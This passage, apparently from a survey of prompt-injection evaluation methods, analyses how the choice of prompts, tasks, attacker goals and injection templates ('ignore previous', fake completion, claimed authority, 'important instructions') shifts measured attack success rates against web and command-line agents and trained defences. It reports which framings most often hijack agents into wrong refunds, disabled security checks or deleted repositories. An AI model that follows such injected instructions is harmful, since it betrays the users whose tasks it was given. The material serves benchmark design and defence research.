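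Adversarial filtering is still useful for checking whether new models have overcome old weaknesses, and it spares evaluators thousands of runs in which the attack has no effect. Filtering has become more tempting since 2023 because fixed attacks now fail so often. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven web-browsing agents, including ones running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. After up to 64 adapted attempts per task, the rates rose to 30.7% for Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.8% for the others.

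On 284 of those tasks, the adapted attacks hijacked all seven agents. An evaluator might reasonably drop these tasks from a comparison because they do not help to rank the agents. Doing so would remove about nine-tenths of the tasks on which Sonnet 5 was hijacked. On the remaining 740 tasks, Sonnet 5's hijacking rate would be about 4% and GPT-5.5's about 52%. The order would stay the same, but Sonnet 5 would look much safer.

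### Removing prompts because of their content

An evaluator can also filter prompts without checking whether attacks succeed on them. Chen and Yao (2024), in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, studied an attack that adds an invented exchange to the user's message so that the model takes the original request as already answered. They searched the goal-hijacking part of Safety-Prompts, a Chinese collection, for phrases that tell a model to ignore what came before and output something else. They treated the text before the phrase as the user's request and the text after it as the attacker's instruction. They then removed instructions involving discrimination, violence or crime, and randomly selected 200 of the remaining cases for each of two platforms, ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen.

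Removing the harmful instructions probably raised the success rate. Unlike the filtering in *Tensor Trust*, though, it serves the purpose of the test, because safety refusals can be mistaken for resistance to hijacking. The phrase search is harder to defend as a sampling method, because it selects only requests that were paired with one style of attack in the collection, and these may differ from the rest.

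The strongest version of the attack succeeded in 92.0% of attempts on GPT-4o and 84.5% on Qwen2.5, compared with 78.7% and 69.3% for the plain command to ignore the request. Those models are now old, but newer ones can still have high rates on other prompt sets. GPT-5.6, for example, averaged 61% under the impersonation attack in LongPIBench. Chen and Yao's comparison of attacks within each model is sound because they tested every attack on the same requests. Their comparison between platforms is weaker if, as their description suggests, they drew a separate 200 requests for each. They ran every case five times and the rates varied by only a percentage point or two, but those repeats do not measure how much the rates would change with a different 200 requests.

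They say the set is small because they tested the public websites, to come closer to real use, and could send only about one request every ten minutes. At that pace, testing a single model on 200 cases with four attacks and five repetitions takes four weeks. More cases with fewer repetitions would have been a better use of the time, given how little the repetitions differed.

### How much the rate varies between tasks

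*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, has enough different tasks to show how much their selection matters. It includes 40 tasks and 56 attacks, and tests 19 models. Across 26,220 attack runs without defences, the average ASR was 19.6%, with a language model judging the outcomes. The rates for individual tasks, averaged over the models tested on each, range from 4.6% to 51.6%.

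| Task | ASR | Models tested | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writing | 51.6% | 19 | 721 |
| File organisation | 49.9% | 19 | 724 |
| Security (task 9) | 49.1% | 19 | 742 |
| Setting up software dependencies | 47.9% | 19 | 729 |
| Security (task 28) | 8.5% | 15 | 553 |
| Bug fix (task 35) | 6.9% | 15 | 514 |
| Image processing | 4.6% | 18 | 701 |

A benchmark made only of the four tasks with the highest attack success rates (ASRs) would have an ASR of about 50%, and one made only of INFUSE's ten bug-fixing tasks would have an ASR of just under 10%. Giving each category a fixed share of the prompts would not completely solve this problem, since two tasks labelled "security" differ by 40 points. Only 11 of the 40 tasks have rates above the average of 19.6%, and the median is about 12%.

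The data don't show that technical writing makes agents easier to hijack, because the tasks also differed in the attacks they faced and in difficulty. An attack that hides in a configuration file can run only on a task that has one, so different tasks faced different selections of the 56 attacks. With no attack present, the models completed the technical writing task 22% of the time and the image processing task 78% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that task, difficulty and compatible attacks vary together. They looked more closely at five tasks with high attack success rates and found that all of them required the agent to explore its surroundings before acting. This is a plausible reason for the high rates, but they did not examine a matching group of tasks with low rates, which may involve just as much exploring.

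When Nguyen and colleagues compared defences, they chose the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, because a defence can only be shown to work where attacks would otherwise succeed. On up to ten such tasks and 20 of the attacks, the attack success rate without a defence was 58.2%. The five models in this comparison averaged about 25% on the full benchmark, so the choice of tasks and attacks more than doubled their rate. They state that results from this subset do not carry over to the full benchmark.

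The user's task does not always matter this much. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 attack trials on six industrial tasks, with average attack success rates between 59.0% for customs classification and 70.4% for quality-control inspection. The type of injected instruction made a bigger difference than the task. The six tasks may have been more alike than those in INFUSE, and an evaluator can only find out how much the task matters by testing several kinds.

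### When the task mix reverses the order of two models

The choice of tasks can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose an attack hijacks model A on 40% of email summaries and 5% of bug fixes, and model B on 25% of email summaries and 15% of bug fixes. Two evaluators who each test both models on 100 prompts, with the same attack and the same success check, could disagree about which model is safer if they use different mixes of the two tasks.

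| Prompt set | Model A | Model B | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 summaries, 20 bug fixes | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33% | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15% = 23% | B |
| 20 summaries, 80 bug fixes | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% | 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 15% = 17% | A |

The ranking of A and B reverses when summaries make up 40% of the set. B is the better choice for a company that mainly wants help with email, and A is better for one that mainly fixes bugs, but a reader who sees only the overall rates cannot tell which to choose.

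Real models can differ in the same way. In LongPIBench, the simplest attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for 100% of résumés and 21% of email threads, while the same attack on Qwen3 8B succeeded for 58% and 91%. In a test set made up of these two tasks, Llama would look safer only if résumés were less than about 63% of the total.

If one model has a lower ASR than another on every type of task, its overall ASR is also lower however the types are weighted, provided that both models face the same prompts. If they face different prompts, the safer model can have the higher overall ASR, because it may have had more of the dangerous tasks. The number of runs per model in INFUSE ranges from 94 to 1,977. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model with 94, has an ASR of 20.2% in the main results, but 53.0% on the 20 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues used to compare agent programs. By the first figure, it would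 rank close to the average, but by the second, it appears to be one of the most vulnerable models they tested.

### What to disclose

To judge or reuse an ASR, a reader needs to know where the prompts came from, including the version of the collection and whether people or a model wrote them. Ideally, the evaluator publishes the full list of prompts. If privacy or security prevents this, the evaluator can publish the number of prompts of each type and a few harmless examples.

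Evaluators should list filters in the order they applied them, with the number of cases before and after each one. If a filter depends on model behaviour, they should name the models and give the exact rule, since "at least one of three" and "at least two of three" produce different benchmarks. If possible, they should also report the ASR on a random sample taken before filtering, so that readers can see how much the selection raised or lowered the rate.

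Exclusions include runs that crashed, prompts the model could not handle even without an attack, and untested combinations. Reports should also mention runs that ended early. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. Cases without an attack can also end up in an average. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), including unmodified requests lowered one average success rate from 68.3% to 62.1%.

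Papers need to state their weights even when they are equal, because "equal" could mean equal across models, runs or tasks. INFUSE's 19.6% weights every model equally. Weighting every run equally would give about 19.2%, and weighting every task equally about 17.7%. These figures are close, but the invented example shows that they need not be. If a paper publishes the rate and the number of runs for each combination of model and task, readers can apply the weights that match their own use.

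## Choosing what the attacker tries to achieve

The attacker's goal affects the success rate even when the rest of the attack stays the same. When Perez and Ribeiro changed only the sentence that GPT-3 was supposed to print, their success rate changed by up to 21 percentage points. Yet evaluators usually put more work into the wording of an attack than into its goal. They pick a goal that is easy to detect, such as making the model print a fixed word, and then try many ways of asking for it.

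Let S(a, δ) be 1 if the injected instruction δ makes the model carry out the attack goal a, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who fixes the goal and tries many instructions estimates

max_δ S(a, δ)

for that goal alone. A fully robust model would have S(a, δ) = 0 for every goal that an attacker might have.

The results for web-browsing agents in *BrowseSafe++* differ sharply between two kinds of goal. With an answer-only goal, the attacker wants the agent to give a particular reply. With a state-changing goal, the attacker wants it to change something in the application. These are the success rates after up to 64 adapted attempts per task:

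| Model running the agent | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |

Judging by the overall rates, about 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals. With only state-changing goals, Sonnet 5's overall rate might have been about 8% instead of 31%. But the two columns come from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the goal.

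### How NTBench generates its goals

Gong and colleagues built NTBench to make this comparison. They suspected that a model might reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task but follow instructions that ask for a slightly wrong version of it. In their workshop example, an announcement with the wrong starting time still looks like an announcement, unlike a single unrelated word.

They define near goals with a correct outcome as the reference point. Let D be the set of outcomes that are wrong or harmful for a given task, y an acceptable outcome, and d a measure of how much two outcomes differ. The near goals within a distance ε are

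{a ∈ D : d(a, y) ≤ ε}.

A paraphrase of the correct answer is close to y but is not in D, so it does not count. The unrelated word is in D but too far away. Gong and colleagues never calculate d or choose a value for ε. They ask a language model for the smallest deviation that matters, so "near" describes only what they asked for.

The reference outcome for a language task is a model's answer without any attack. For an agent, it is the next step in the benchmark's own solution. The generating model is given this reference, the task and the document, and proposes several goals, each with an instruction to achieve it. On the "incorrect" track, the goal must change an answer, claim or operation that matters to the task. On the "harmful" track, someone who acts on the result must also end up materially worse off, for instance by losing money or revealing private information.

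| Task | Correct outcome | Fixed goal | Near goal, incorrect | Near goal, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the adrenal gland produces | Adrenaline and noradrenaline | Send the user to a login page | Name only adrenaline | Tell a paramedic that it is cortisol |
| Write the next line of a program | Create a module | Add an advertisement as a comment | Assign a value to a variable instead | Turn off a security check |
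| Set up a recurring bank payment | Pay 50 from 1 April | Change the user's password | Pay 50 from 2 April | Pay 51 from 1 April |
| Star a code repository that has no stars | Star that repository | Give an outsider access | Star another repository | Delete the repository first |

Gong and colleagues filter the generated goals because some are acceptable answers. On the incorrect track, a language model compares each proposed answer with the reference and rejects it if they agree on everything essential. For agents, a simpler rule removes an action only if it exactly matches a later step in the official solution. On the harmful track, a model checks for seven kinds of harm, based partly on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent's action must also be possible with the available tools, and another model must produce it when told to follow the instruction.

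Three experts then checked 150 of the surviving goals in each of four groups. For language tasks, they judged 91.3% of the incorrect goals and 86.7% of the harmful ones valid by majority vote. For agents, the figures were 98.0% and 92.0%.

### Seven models on fixed and near goals

The 1,399 language tasks come from ten datasets that Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) assembled for *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences. The tasks cover question answering, information extraction, summaries and code. The fixed goals also come from *PIArena* and fall into four categories: phishing links, advertisements, false claims that the user has lost access, and fake system errors.

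For each task, Gong and colleagues tried three instructions with fixed goals and three from each near track. They did not tailor the instructions to particular models or add persuasive framing. They told the models in a system message that the document was untrusted. An attack counts as successful only if the specified deviation appears in the run with the attack and not in a run without it. The table gives ASR@3, with each of the three instructions counting as one attempt.

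| Model | Fixed goals | Near goals, incorrect | Near goals, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Six of the seven models look close to immune when tested with fixed goals alone. Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection, has an ASR of 3.2% on these goals. On the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, it followed instructions with incorrect near goals in 36.7% of cases and harmful ones in 18.4%. For every model, a single attempt at an incorrect near goal succeeded more often than three attempts at fixed goals.

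The ranking also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer than Claude Opus 5 on fixed goals, but Claude has much lower rates on both kinds of near goal. Gong and colleagues emphasise that Gemini does best on incorrect goals and Claude on harmful ones, but the two differ on harmful goals by only about three tasks out of 1,399, so they are practically tied there. DeepSeek is last and Meta-SecAlign second to last in every column.

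The increase varies with the task. On code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 0% for fixed goals to 56.6% for incorrect goals and 49.5% for harmful ones. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, it rose from 0.5% for fixed goals to 16.5% for incorrect goals and 2.5% for harmful ones. The rate was higher for incorrect goals than for fixed ones in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and higher for harmful goals than for fixed ones in 63 of them.

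Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in agents. On AgentDojo, ASR@3 for incorrect goals ranged from 7.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while no model exceeded 5.9% for fixed goals. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents often have to follow useful instructions from third parties, attacks with incorrect goals succeeded in 16.5% to 43.4% of cases, and those with fixed goals in at most 6.3%.

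### Is the goal responsible for the difference?

One possible reason for the higher rates is that a model already considers near goals plausible answers. Gong and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability per token. For a correct answer y, an attack goal a and an input x without an attack, the gap is

gap = (1/|y|) log p(y | x) − (1/|a|) log p(a | x),

where |y| and |a| are the lengths in tokens. A small gap means that the model finds the attacker's answer almost as likely as the correct one, so the injected instruction has less to overcome. With Meta-SecAlign as the scoring model, the median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect near goals than for fixed ones, depending on the type of task. For harmful goals, it was 45% to 61% smaller.

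This fits their explanation, but the fixed-goal and near-goal attacks also differ in how well they suit the document. Geng and colleagues had a language model write each fixed-goal instruction for one question and document. For NTBench, Gong and colleagues drew three instructions at random from the pool of 1,700. In their example, the document about the adrenal gland contains an instruction to send the user to a login page with a basketball-themed address. A model might ignore this instruction because it is out of place, even if it would follow a login-page instruction that fitted the document. The near-goal instructions always fit, because the generator wrote them for that document.

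When Geng and colleagues used instructions that fit the documents in SQuAD v2, the attacks succeeded in 70% of cases on GPT-5 and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks with fixed goals can therefore succeed often under conditions other than NTBench's. But NTBench used newer models from both developers and a different test setup, so these figures do not show how much the mismatch matters there. Rerunning NTBench with each document's own fixed-goal instructions would help separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the fit.

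The agent tests have a similar problem. The generator could present a near goal as correcting a mistake in the user's request, which gives the agent a reason to comply. The success checks also differ between near and fixed goals. A near goal that requires a tool call succeeds when the agent calls the right tool with the right key arguments, even if the call doesn't have its intended effect. For fixed goals, the benchmark's own function checks the state of the environment. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that each rate describes failures under its own criterion. The language tests don't have this difference, since the same language model judged the fixed and near attacks.

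"Near" also combines two properties that Chang and colleagues treat separately: whether an injection is on the topic of the user's request and whether it leaves the original task intact. An injection that adds an advertisement to the end of a correct summary is off-topic but preserves the task, while one that substitutes a false summary is on-topic but disrupts it. An evaluator who tested all four combinations on the same documents could learn which property makes a model more likely to comply.

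Invalid goals could also inflate the near rates. In the expert audit, 8.7% of the incorrect goals for language tasks were not real errors, and a model may be especially willing to follow an instruction that does no harm. This could explain only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. The model followed 15.9% of individual instructions on the incorrect track, so even if it had followed every invalid one, about 7% would remain, compared with 0.1% for fixed goals. Gemini followed only 3.7%, so the audit cannot rule out that most of its successes had invalid goals. This is unlikely, but auditing only the successful attacks would settle it.

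### How much damage a near goal does

A wrong starting time is usually less serious than a stolen password. If c is the average damage from a successful attack, the expected damage per attacked task is

expected damage = ASR × c.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, incorrect near goals succeeded about 80 times as often as fixed ones, so in this test they would cause more damage overall if the average error did more than one-eightieth as much damage as the average fixed attack. For DeepSeek, they succeeded 3.3 times as often, so the average error would have to do nearly a third as much damage.

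This calculation assumes that attackers pursue both kinds of goal equally often, but most attackers choose a goal because they profit from it, and a phisher gains nothing from a late workshop. Gong and colleagues' best answer to this objection is the harmful track, which shows that models also follow near-goal instructions that do real harm. However, the amount of harm varies a lot. NTBench's harmful goals include both deleting a repository and increasing a payment from 50 to 51, and each counts as one success.

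NTBench also doesn't show that a phisher could succeed more often by disguising the phishing link as part of a correct answer. Testing this would require keeping the link as the goal and changing only how the rest of the response looks, which Gong and colleagues leave to future work. Their results support testing more kinds of goal, but they don't show that any particular attacker can now achieve more.

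The generator's access to the reference answer matters less for some goals than for others. An attacker who adds a line to planning notes can read the correct starting time in them and ask for a different one. Predicting an agent's next tool call and its exact arguments is much harder without the reference answer. Gong and colleagues did not test a generator with less information, so the agent results in particular may overstate what an attacker without the answer could do.

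### A false statement can mislead without a hijack

Suppose a model writes a workshop announcement from planning notes, and an attacker has added a line to the notes. The model may write that the workshop starts at eleven because the line gives that time and the model treats it as fact, or because the line is an instruction to write "eleven" and the model follows it. The announcement is the same in both cases, so a judge who sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

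Geng and colleagues planted false information, without any explicit instruction, in documents that models used to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-4B gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. SecAlign++, a model trained to resist prompt injection, did so in 58%, although ordinary injected instructions succeeded against it in only 5% of cases on the same dataset. They argue that a defence cannot solve this problem by looking for instructions, because there may be none, and the model often has no way to check the facts.

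Some of NTBench's successes may therefore be cases of misinformation. Gong and colleagues exclude errors that the model makes when nobody has changed the document, but they did not run a test with the same falsehood inserted as a plain statement. With such a test, an evaluator could estimate the effect of the instruction itself:

effect of the instruction = ASR(instruction) − ASR(plain statement).

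Suppose an instruction to write "eleven" works in 33% of cases and a plain statement that the workshop starts at eleven works in 20%. Phrasing the falsehood as an instruction then adds 13 percentage points. Belief in a falsehood is a less likely explanation for other results, such as a model changing a line of code or an agent starring the wrong repository. But a comment in a program may still be legitimate guidance about what to write next.

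People arrive an hour late whether the model obeyed a command or believed a false claim, but the choice of defence depends on which happened. Training a model to ignore commands in documents should make it less likely to obey them, but may do little to stop it from believing false claims.

### Tampering with a task in progress

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts text as a prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it looks like an instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. An agent that pays the larger amount has let the buyer set the refund, which the user had reserved for the order record. If the user had asked only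 for the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation and not an injection, because the buyer would be the designated source.

By this rule, a line in the planning notes that says "eleven" is an attack only if its author has no authority to set the time. The rule works best when the request makes clear who decides, so Zhang and colleagues made sure every request did. Two people independently checked whether each of 111 draft cases met the researchers' conditions. They agreed least often, in 84.7% of cases, on whether the request settled the decision and the attack contradicted it. After revisions and exclusions, 90 cases remained, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace.

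Gong and colleagues varied the goal, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful outcome of each case the same and varied the reason for it. They identified six beliefs that an attacker can target and wrote up to three attacks for each. They discarded any attack that would not justify the outcome by itself or that targeted the wrong belief, which left 1,343 attacks. Each case also has one attack that combines several reasons. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, with and without defences. One defence, the "isolator" from the DRIFT system, removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent reads them.

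| Belief that the attacker targets | Example in the refund case | ASR, no defence | ASR, DRIFT isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | A direct request for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Policy supposedly adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will supposedly cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system supposedly can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
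| The meaning of a record | The recorded amount supposedly excludes repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorised amount is supposedly higher | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, three of the other five kinds of attack had higher average success rates than direct requests. The evidence is clear only for attacks on the decision rule, which succeeded 6.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). For false claims about the available actions and the current state, the intervals for the difference include zero.

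The results with the isolator are more convincing. It cut the success rate by more than four-fifths for direct requests but by only about a third for false claims about the current state. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have concluded that it stops almost all attacks. There were more attacks of the other kinds, but a difference remained when direct requests and the other kinds were each limited to three attacks per case. Direct requests then succeeded at least once in 5.5% of cases, and the other kinds in 16.7%.

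A dispute over a used camera shows how this can happen. The buyer's measurements show the camera is slower than the listing promised, and the seller wants the agent to refuse a refund. A direct demand for refusal failed against all five models. A claim that the manufacturer's service centre had tested the camera and found no fault succeeded against three. The attack that combined several reasons failed against all five, so a longer argument isn't necessarily more effective.

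How well each type of reason works also depends on the attacker's goal. Direct requests succeeded in 22.9% of runs when the attacker wanted to change text that the agent writes, such as a message, but in only 9.4% when the attacker wanted to change a specific field, such as an amount. False claims about the current state showed the opposite pattern, with 12.7% for text and 23.3% for fields, although the interval for that difference just includes zero. Averaged over all attacks, the two types of goal had similar success rates, 19.2% for text and 15.5% for fields. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would miss that direct requests work much better for changing text than for changing fields.

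Defences that restrict an agent's tools did little against these attacks. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. An agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool, so the policy has to allow it, and the policy often can't set the correct amount in advance because the agent learns it only during the task. With GLM-5, Progent blocked 5 of the 64 tampered calls that the researchers examined. A stricter system, CaMeL, tracks where each value comes from and lowered the success rate to 1.3%. But agents using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

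All 90 cases in the benchmark involve tampering with the user's task, so it cannot confirm NTBench's finding that near goals succeed more often than distant ones. It does show that, even when the goal is close to the user's task, a defence can stop most direct requests and still miss false claims that lead to the same outcome.

### Training on near goals

The choice of goals also affects defences, because developers train models on examples of attacks. In the training examples for Meta-SecAlign, the attacker's goal is often far from the correct answer. If the user asks whether a forecast is sunny and the correct answer is "True", the injected instruction might ask for the result of a multiplication, such as "98". *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) replaces such goals with ones closer to the correct answer. In this example, the injected instruction asks whether the forecast suggests rain,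 and the attacker's answer is "False".

They first checked whether a model with the older training was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when it was close to the correct one. Across 6,133 examples, the distance between the two answers had a correlation of −0.22 with the log-probability of the attacker's answer. Closer answers were more likely, as they expected, but distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log-probability.

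LocalAlign starts with a model that already has the older kind of training. A language model then writes a near-goal instruction for each example, and further training teaches the defended model to prefer the correct answer. The training puts more weight on examples with a small margin

m = log p(correct answer | x) − log p(attacker's answer | x),

where x is the input with the injected instruction. These are the examples in which the attacker's answer competes most closely with the correct one. Generating a near goal takes one call to a language model. Searching for the most effective wording of every training attack would have taken about 32,000 GPU-hours, whereas standard training took 2.5 hours on two GPUs.

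The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the highest success rate among several handwritten attacks.

| Test set | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign without near goals | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper (questions about scientific papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| InjecAgent (single tool calls) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
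| Open-Prompt-Injection (short language tasks) | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative because it isolates the effect of near goals. Near goals made a large difference on the first three test sets and none on the fourth, where the attack success rate was already zero. LocalAlign still has weaknesses, as the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose to 23% when the attacks also imitated the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text.

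The paper describes the model's general abilities as comparable to those before any defence. That is mostly fair, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. Most of this drop came from the older training, Meta-SecAlign, which had already lowered the score to 75.2%.

None of the seven models in NTBench was trained with LocalAlign. A model that was might do well on NTBench partly because the attacker goals in its training data were written in a similar way. In both projects, a language model sees the correct answer and writes an instruction for a close but wrong alternative. A more demanding test would use near goals from another source, such as the 90 cases of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker often gives the agent a false reason instead of an order.

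## Choosing the injected instructions and covering the kinds of attack

After choosing an attack goal, most evaluators insert it into a template, a fixed piece of text with a gap for the goal, instead of writing a new instruction for every case. This lets them combine a handful of templates with hundreds of goals and documents. For a template τ and an attack goal a, the injected instruction is δ = τ(a). If every δ comes from the same τ, the test covers only one way of asking, even when the goals are varied and the user prompts are well chosen.

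### The standard templates

Papers on prompt injection reuse a few types of template. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes five of the types below. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on a defence, includes the type that claims authority.

| Type | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| Plain request | The attacker's instruction simply follows the data |
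| Escape characters | Line breaks or control characters suggest that a new part of the input has begun |
| Ignoring the context | The text states that the earlier instructions no longer apply |
| Fake completion | An invented answer makes the user's task look finished, so the instruction reads like the next request |
| Claimed authority | The instruction appears to come from the system or an administrator |
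| Combined | Several of these ideas at once |

Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 attack mostly relied on telling the model to ignore the context, and Chen and Yao's invented exchange was a fake completion. The names for these types are not fully consistent across papers. Shah and colleagues' example of a plain request also tells the model to ignore the text above it, which *BASIS* would count as a different type. Comparisons between papers should therefore use the templates themselves.

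A single template is also weak evidence about its type of attack, since even the choice of verb affected the results in Perez and Ribeiro's tests. *BASIS* partly deals with this by using three phrasings of each type, chosen with equal probability. But all its attacks end with an instruction to output nothing else, so they provide little evidence about attacks that let the model finish the user's task and do something extra.

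### The same goals in different words

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model to write attacks and compared its attacks with six templates from AgentDojo. They tested each template on the same 949 pairs of user task and attack goal. The direct request contains only the attacker's task. "Important instructions" is written as a personal message from the user, with the model's name and a request to do the attacker's task before returning to the original one. "Tool knowledge" adds information about the tools the attack needs. The table shows the attack success rates.

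| Template | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.53% | 0.53% | 3.16% | 3.97% | 1.60% |
| Ignore previous | 2.21% | 1.58% | 6.22% | 13.03% | 0.32% |
| Important instructions | 8.01% | 23.60% | 22.87% | 20.22% | 1.17% |
| InjecAgent | 1.79% | 2.42% | 4.00% | 4.67% | 0.11% |
| System message | 0.63% | 1.37% | 2.63% | 4.09% | 1.17% |
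| Tool knowledge | 4.64% | 15.49% | 11.91% | 20.48% | 0.64% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the direct request succeeded in 5 of the 949 cases, while the "important instructions" attack succeeded in 224 with the same tasks and goals.

The template also affects comparisons between models. An evaluator who used only "ignore previous" would conclude that GPT-4.1 nano is about eight times as easy to hijack as Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% intervals of 11.1% to 15.4% for GPT-4.1 nano and 1.0% to 2.6% for Gemini). With "important instructions", Gemini has the higher rate, but the intervals overlap (21.0% to 26.4% for Gemini and 17.8% to 22.9% for GPT-4.1 nano).

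Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally vulnerable. The difference here is 3.4 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 7.1 if we treat the two results as independent samples. The data therefore fit anything from no difference to a moderate one. Both models faced the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would probably give a more precise estimate.

On GPT-5 nano, the direct request had the highest success rate of the six. It succeeded about 15 times, compared with 11 for "important instructions", a difference that could easily be chance, but it did clearly better than "ignore previous" and the InjecAgent template. A tester who left out the direct request because it had done badly on Gemini would have missed its success on GPT-5 nano.

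Whether newer models resist injection better also depends on the template. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of the direct request stayed the same, while that of "important instructions" almost tripled. Chen and colleagues suggest that newer models resist templates better because of improved safety training. GPT-5 nano fits this explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash does not. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) also found no clear link with release date when the attacks imitated the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. These attacks succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% on the much newer GPT-4.1 mini, 68% on GPT-4o mini and 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

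Chen and colleagues also report template results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these as coming from AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, but the rates probably come from the full benchmark. One rate is 1.16%, which is impossible in a single run of 144 cases, where one success is 0.69% and two are 1.39%. The rates match whole numbers of successes out of 949, such as 11 and 32. The paper compares them with a result for the trained attacker that does seem to come from the banking cases, so the comparison probably mixes two sets of cases.

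A template can disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed the user's task in 41.9% of cases with the direct request and 20.4% with "tool knowledge". "Tool knowledge" hijacked the agent in only 15.5% of cases, so at least some of the 21.5-point drop came from cases where the attack failed. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5 in INFUSE. Only 8.4% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

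### The best template depends on the defence

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, tested four versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 cases. Each case hides an extra request in the data, and a particular word in the reply suggests that the model followed it. One version has no defence. The other three were trained to resist injection, each with a different method: Meta-SecAlign; GRPO, which gives one reward for each whole answer; and SecOPD, the paper's own method, which gives feedback on every token.

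| Template and position | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, after the data | 82.2% | 23.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Plain request, before the data | 72.0% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Ignoring the context, after the data | 79.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Ignoring the context, before the data | 64.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Fake completion | 97.1% | 7.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
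| Fake completion and ignoring the context | 96.8% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| At least one of the six | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |

Over all six templates, GRPO is much safer than Meta-SecAlign. But a tester with time for only one template might choose fake completion, because it works best on the undefended model, and on that template Meta-SecAlign looks slightly safer. The plain request succeeds 23.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and only 2.9% against GRPO. Adding a claim that the earlier instructions no longer apply makes the plain request less effective against Meta-SecAlign, perhaps because the model has learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack.

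The last row counts a case as a success if any template works on it. This rate can't be lower than that of the best single template or higher than the sum of all the rates:

maxⱼ ASRⱼ ≤ ASR(any) ≤ Σⱼ ASRⱼ.

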